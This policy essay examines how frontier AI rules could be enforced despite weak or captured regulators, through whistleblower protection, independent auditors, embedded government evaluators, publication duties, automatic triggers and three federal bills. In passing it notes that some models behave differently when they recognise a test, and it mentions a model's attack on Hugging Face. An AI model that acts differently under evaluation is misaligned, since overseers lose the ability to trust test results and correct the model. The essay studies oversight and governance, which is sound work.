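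American pressure on these rules is well documented. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice that spring, and in August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. But Europeans wanted a delay too. In July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were also late. American pressure plausibly influenced the omnibus, but much of the delay would probably have happened without it.

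The AI Office is more exposed to such pressure than a national privacy regulator because it belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates Europe's trade with the United States. An official who proposes to fine an American developer may have colleagues trying to avert a tariff on European cars. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected, but it announced the €2.95 billion fine days later. In December it fined X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms, and later that month the US government denied visas to a former commissioner and four other Europeans. The Commission was evidently willing to accept political consequences in those cases. Neither case shows what it would do about a recall, which would take a model away from European businesses that depend on it.

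### Public opinion and ballot measures

Opinion polls show that the public favours AI regulation by wide margins. This support influences enforcement mainly through elected officials. A state attorney general who plans to run for governor can gain votes by suing an unpopular company, which may help explain why attorneys general from both parties have done so. The same motive gives them a reason to choose cases that voters easily understand. In the October suits, harm to children came first, and the security of test environments came further down the list.

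In about half the states, citizens can also put a law on the ballot themselves, and such a law can create real enforcement. California's Proposition 24, which voters approved in 2020, set up a privacy agency with guaranteed yearly funding and barred legislators from weakening the law without voters' approval. The threat of a ballot measure can also push a company to compromise. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival California initiatives on chatbots and children.

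Companies can also use ballot measures. Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million in 2020 supporting Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their California drivers as contractors. Proposition 64, another ballot measure that business groups supported, created the limit on private suits that now hinders the advocacy groups. Small groups with a lot at stake have much the same advantage in a statewide campaign as in a legislature.

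The data centre measures on ballots in November 2026 gave voters a different kind of control. A community can refuse land, tax breaks or planning permission to a company that needs all of them, and a data centre is harder to hide than a test result. Local refusals can raise a developer's costs and slow its growth, though it can often build elsewhere. These refusals do not give anyone the right to inspect a model, and a developer could meet every local condition and still conceal its test results.

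A Californian city could not use a ballot measure to demand those results either. Although California objects to federal preemption, its own law, SB 53, preempts any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

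## Rules designed to survive a weak or captured regulator

Legislators who doubt that a future regulator will do its job can write a law that does not depend on the regulator alone. If the regulator stops looking for breaches, employees or outside testers may still find them, and if it declines to act, a court or a state attorney general can. Asterisk argues that good policy has to assume "one's allies will not be in power forever". Each of the main designs for such a law protects one or two steps of enforcement and does not strengthen the others.

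### Whistleblower protection

Employees are often the only people who know about a hidden test result, so protecting them mainly helps detection. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the securities regulator. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

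Existing American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, so they are poorly suited to the AI industry, which is subject to few laws. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Asterisk explains that it would also protect employees who report a security vulnerability, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. An engineer who reported an alarming test result could therefore be protected even if hiding the result broke no law.

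A dismissed employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court, so officials who ignored the complaint could delay the case but not stop it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, has a similar provision. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases that the department's investigators decided in that law's first three years. Some of those complaints were no doubt weak, but the low success rate gave employees with strong complaints good reason to want to go to court.

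Asterisk acknowledges that a hostile department could rush out a poorly justified decision within the 180 days. That may be difficult, because under similar laws an employee can object to the investigators' first finding and ask for a hearing, and the department would have to finish both stages before the deadline. The AI bill's lack of a financial reward is probably a bigger weakness. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. A researcher at a frontier developer may also own shares worth far more than any back pay.

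### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

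The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that one of the three believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

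The two accounts are partly compatible, because a researcher could break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was without seeing the messages.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not have covered the conversations with METR. As introduced, it protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who have authority to deal with the problem, while METR is a private research group. The researchers would also have to show that they were reporting a danger OpenAI had failed to address, but much of what a safety team tells an evaluator is ordinary technical discussion.

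They would have a better case if they had raised the same concerns with their managers, because the bill does protect internal complaints. The outcome would then depend largely on the burden of proof. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need only show that their report contributed to the dismissal, not that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. If the AI bill had been law with the same standard, and the three had complained on 9 October, they could have gone to court in April 2027 and demanded the investigation file.

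California's SB 53 already protects employees who assess catastrophic risks, which may well include these three, but it also omits outside evaluators from the people they can safely tell. Congress could protect disclosures to evaluators who are bound to keep trade secrets confidential. Without that change, a developer can fire an employee for being too frank with the outsiders it invited to test its models.

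Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed protecting safety teams before a dispute starts. Members would have protection from removal, board-ratified appointments, and separate funding for their work, which would make it harder for a chief executive to remove an inconvenient researcher. But OpenAI says it had cause to fire the three, so even under Caputo's design someone would have to decide whether the stated cause was the real one. A court is better placed to do that than a company's own board.

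### Expertise outside the executive

Advice independent of both lobbyists and the president's officials would help legislators most with the first step of enforcement, which is writing a rule that covers the right conduct.

Congress once got such advice from the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and produced about 750 reports. One report, in 1983, found little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The report gave members a source of information other than the polygraph industry, though it was not the only reason for the ban.

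The president would not control an office like this, but Congress could still defund it, as a new majority did to the old office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that the old office's reports took too long, often more than a year, and such delays would be a much worse fault in AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done some similar work since 2019. According to Asterisk, Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis proposed a bill in 2023 to bring the old office back, so the idea has support in both parties.

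A revived office could not punish anyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give the job of carrying out a law to an official it can remove. The office could still help with detection by telling a committee which documents to subpoena. The FAA lacked that kind of guidance with the 737 MAX.

State attorneys general need similar help, because most lack the staff to evaluate an AI product. An essay in Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of experts, based at the FTC but available to states and courts on neutral terms. A month after it appeared, the Supreme Court let presidents fire FTC commissioners at will. That makes the FTC a much riskier place to base the network, because a president who disliked a state's lawsuit could now have the commission withhold its experts. States could pay for the network themselves instead. Ten experts at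 $500,000 each would cost 25 states $200,000 apiece, less than most would spend on one large case.

### Private auditors and who pays them

A government that cannot hire enough experts can still detect violations by requiring developers to hire outside auditors. This approach is popular with the industry. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

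The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

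The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is far easier than measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and rechecking works only if a second tester can get a comparable answer. But if auditors distort results that anyone with the right instrument can check, they could more easily distort judgements that are impossible to verify.

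Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would do little about this. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A developer could meet that condition and still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but this is a real safeguard only if the evaluator is willing to find such a danger. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic has since said it will revise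 the bill.

Some supporters of private auditing think competition will keep auditors honest. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. That could work for frequent, visible failures, but a verifier who would miss a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe will usually look as good as one who would catch it, and will probably charge less.

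### Evaluators inside the company

Governments can also place their own evaluators inside a developer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. An evaluator who works at the company every day can see a model before the company decides whether to release it. Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so a yearly audit may describe a model that customers no longer use.

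Mehta offers a way to compare kinds of testing. Each tester's hours count in proportion to the tester's independence and level of access:

Weighted testing = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Mehta uses placeholder weights of 1 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the public interface. The hours and independence weights in the following example are invented. If a developer's own team, with an independence weight of 0.3, tests a model for 1,000 hours with full access, its work counts as 300. A private auditor with a weight of 0.7 who spends 1,000 hours on the public interface adds 140, while a government evaluator with a weight of 0.9 and full access adds 450 in only 500 hours. The auditor's total is low mainly because of limited access, and with full access the same hours would count as 700. If a law guarantees independent audits but lets the developer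 decide what auditors may see, the audits lose most of their value.

The small number of developers makes embedding practical. Commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity.

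Officials who work inside a company can come to see things as the company does. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators had examiners working inside the largest banks. A 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim, commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found the New York Fed's supervisors too deferential to the banks. Nuclear regulators also station inspectors at power plants, but they limit how long each may stay at one site. Rotation would be harder in AI because few people could replace an evaluator who had spent a year learning how one company's systems work.

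### Publication and automatic triggers

If a law requires developers to publish safety information themselves, a regulator cannot keep it secret by pausing its own reports. Publication also helps people detect violations and puts pressure on officials to act. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied a rule that required larger Massachusetts water suppliers to mail customers a yearly report on water quality. The suppliers' violations of drinking-water standards fell by 30% to 44%.

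Those suppliers had to report measurements against fixed limits, whereas an AI developer mostly describes its own tests in its own words. Publication rules also need exceptions, which can grow. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Legislators could limit abuse of these exceptions by requiring developers to give the full text to at least one enforcer outside the federal government.

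Another design reduces the regulator's discretion over whether to act. Mehta proposes agreeing in advance that certain test results will automatically trigger tighter safeguards for a developer, such as isolating a model from networks or slowing its deployment. An official who wanted to spare a favoured company would then have to suspend the rule openly instead of doing nothing.

In 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings institutions stay open for years, Congress required them to take set measures as a bank's capital falls through fixed thresholds. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that these measures had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, largely because capital tends to fall only after a bank is already in trouble. Automatic triggers for AI would depend on tests that are newer and less reliable than bank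 accounting, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Secure money and the revolving door

An agency with its own income can keep looking for breaches when politicians want to cut off its funding. Caputo gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest from government securities instead of yearly appropriations, and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms.

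Guaranteed funding protects an agency from a hostile Congress much better than from a hostile director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the president can fire the bureau's director, and in February 2025 a new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

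Limits on the revolving door address a less visible threat to a regulator's decision to act. They usually bar officials, for a year or two after leaving office, from working for the companies they regulated or lobbying on their behalf. Marc Law and Cheryl Long's *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) found that in states with such limits, fewer utility commissioners went on to private-sector jobs, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms.

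That trade-off would be worse in AI. If a researcher could earn $1.5 million a year at a developer, a two-year ban on working for one after leaving the agency could cost them up to $3 million, and many good candidates would not join the agency. A narrower rule would deter fewer candidates. It could bar officials from negotiating for a job with a company while they handle its case, and from contacting their old agency on the company's behalf after they leave.

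### Three federal bills

The three federal proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican backer.

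| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main control over release | No binding federal standards, but a power to block | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and a power to block |
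| Main danger if the president can fire the regulator's head | Lax supervision of the verifiers | Approval as a political favour | Findings that nobody acts on |

None of the bills would make the regulator's head independent. The president has always been able to dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissal changes little here. It is more useful to compare which safeguards in each bill would still work if the president told the regulator to ignore violations or punish a critic.

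A neglectful regulator would weaken MONITOR the least, because developers could not release a model without approval, so inaction would hold models back. But the president could have an official approve one company's model in a week and leave a rival's waiting for months. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If it also required published criteria and deadlines, a rejected developer could at least cite them in court, but nobody would have the same incentive to challenge an approval that was too generous.

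FRONTIER would require less of developers but could provide more ways to enforce its rules if the regulator is passive. According to Trahan's summary of the July version, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike SB 53's single $1 million fine, a daily fine grows while a company hides a result. But if a company gains $100 million from an early launch and has a 10% overall chance of paying, the expected fine would match the gain only after 1,000 days of concealment.

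FRONTIER has other weaknesses. It sets no binding safety standards, so states would mostly enforce paperwork. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on LessWrong, the official in charge could raise the thresholds that decide which models the July version covers, but could not lower them. A captured regulator could therefore exempt more models, while a conscientious successor could not extend coverage to smaller ones that had become dangerous. The earlier House draft that FRONTIER grew out of included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the July bill gave employees no way to report a violation, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

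The SAFE AI Act would do the most for detection, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally. It could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. But the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a model, and an evaluator's warning might go no further than the secretary. The draft's best protection against that is making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim such as Hugging Face could sue whatever the secretary decided. Lawsuits come after the harm, however, and would not help much with a catastrophe.

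Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, its main duties would start in July 2028, less than seven months before the next presidential term. A new president could inherit a regulator that had barely begun work. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so for a year and a half the government would have the bill's most discretionary power without most of its tests and standards.

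A combination of the bills would withstand a weak or captured regulator better than any one of them alone. Congress could take the SAFE AI Act's evaluators and liability rules, add the state enforcement from July's FRONTIER Act, and require evaluators to send serious findings to participating attorneys general as well as to the secretary. States would then have the evidence they now lack. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Senate for several of these elements, including government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to set stricter rules. Any of the three bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

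### The cost of dispersing authority

Dispersed authority is usually slower to act. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with one letter. If a model really were about to help someone release a pathogen, few people would want to wait for three agencies to agree.

Spreading enforcement power across several bodies slows enforcement less if any one of them can act alone than if all must agree. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this choice in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). Suppose three enforcers decide independently, and each acts on half of real breaches and a tenth of false alarms. If any one of them can act alone, together they catch about 88% of real breaches (1 − 0.5³) but also act on 27% of false alarms. If all three must agree, they act on only 0.1% of false alarms but catch about 13% of real breaches.

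An enforcer does more harm by mistakenly halting a product that millions of people use than by mistakenly asking for documents. It therefore makes sense to let many bodies investigate, publish and sue, but to let very few stop a model in an emergency. Courts could review any emergency order shortly afterwards.

State enforcers may also be more lenient than federal ones. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers attribute some of the states' leniency to concern for the local economy. California has similar reasons to be lenient with AI developers, since they pay taxes and employ people there. A federal minimum would limit the damage, but companies would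 still face different judgements about the same conduct.

Dividing authority also gives industry more places to apply pressure. If any one enforcer can act alone, a company has to win over all of them to be safe, which is expensive. But a concession on the rules themselves can spread from one state when others copy its law, as New York copied much of California's. Small offices are also easier to overwhelm. If forty experts are split among four agencies, each agency has ten to face a developer with hundreds. This is a good argument for sharing the experts even where Congress divides the power to act.
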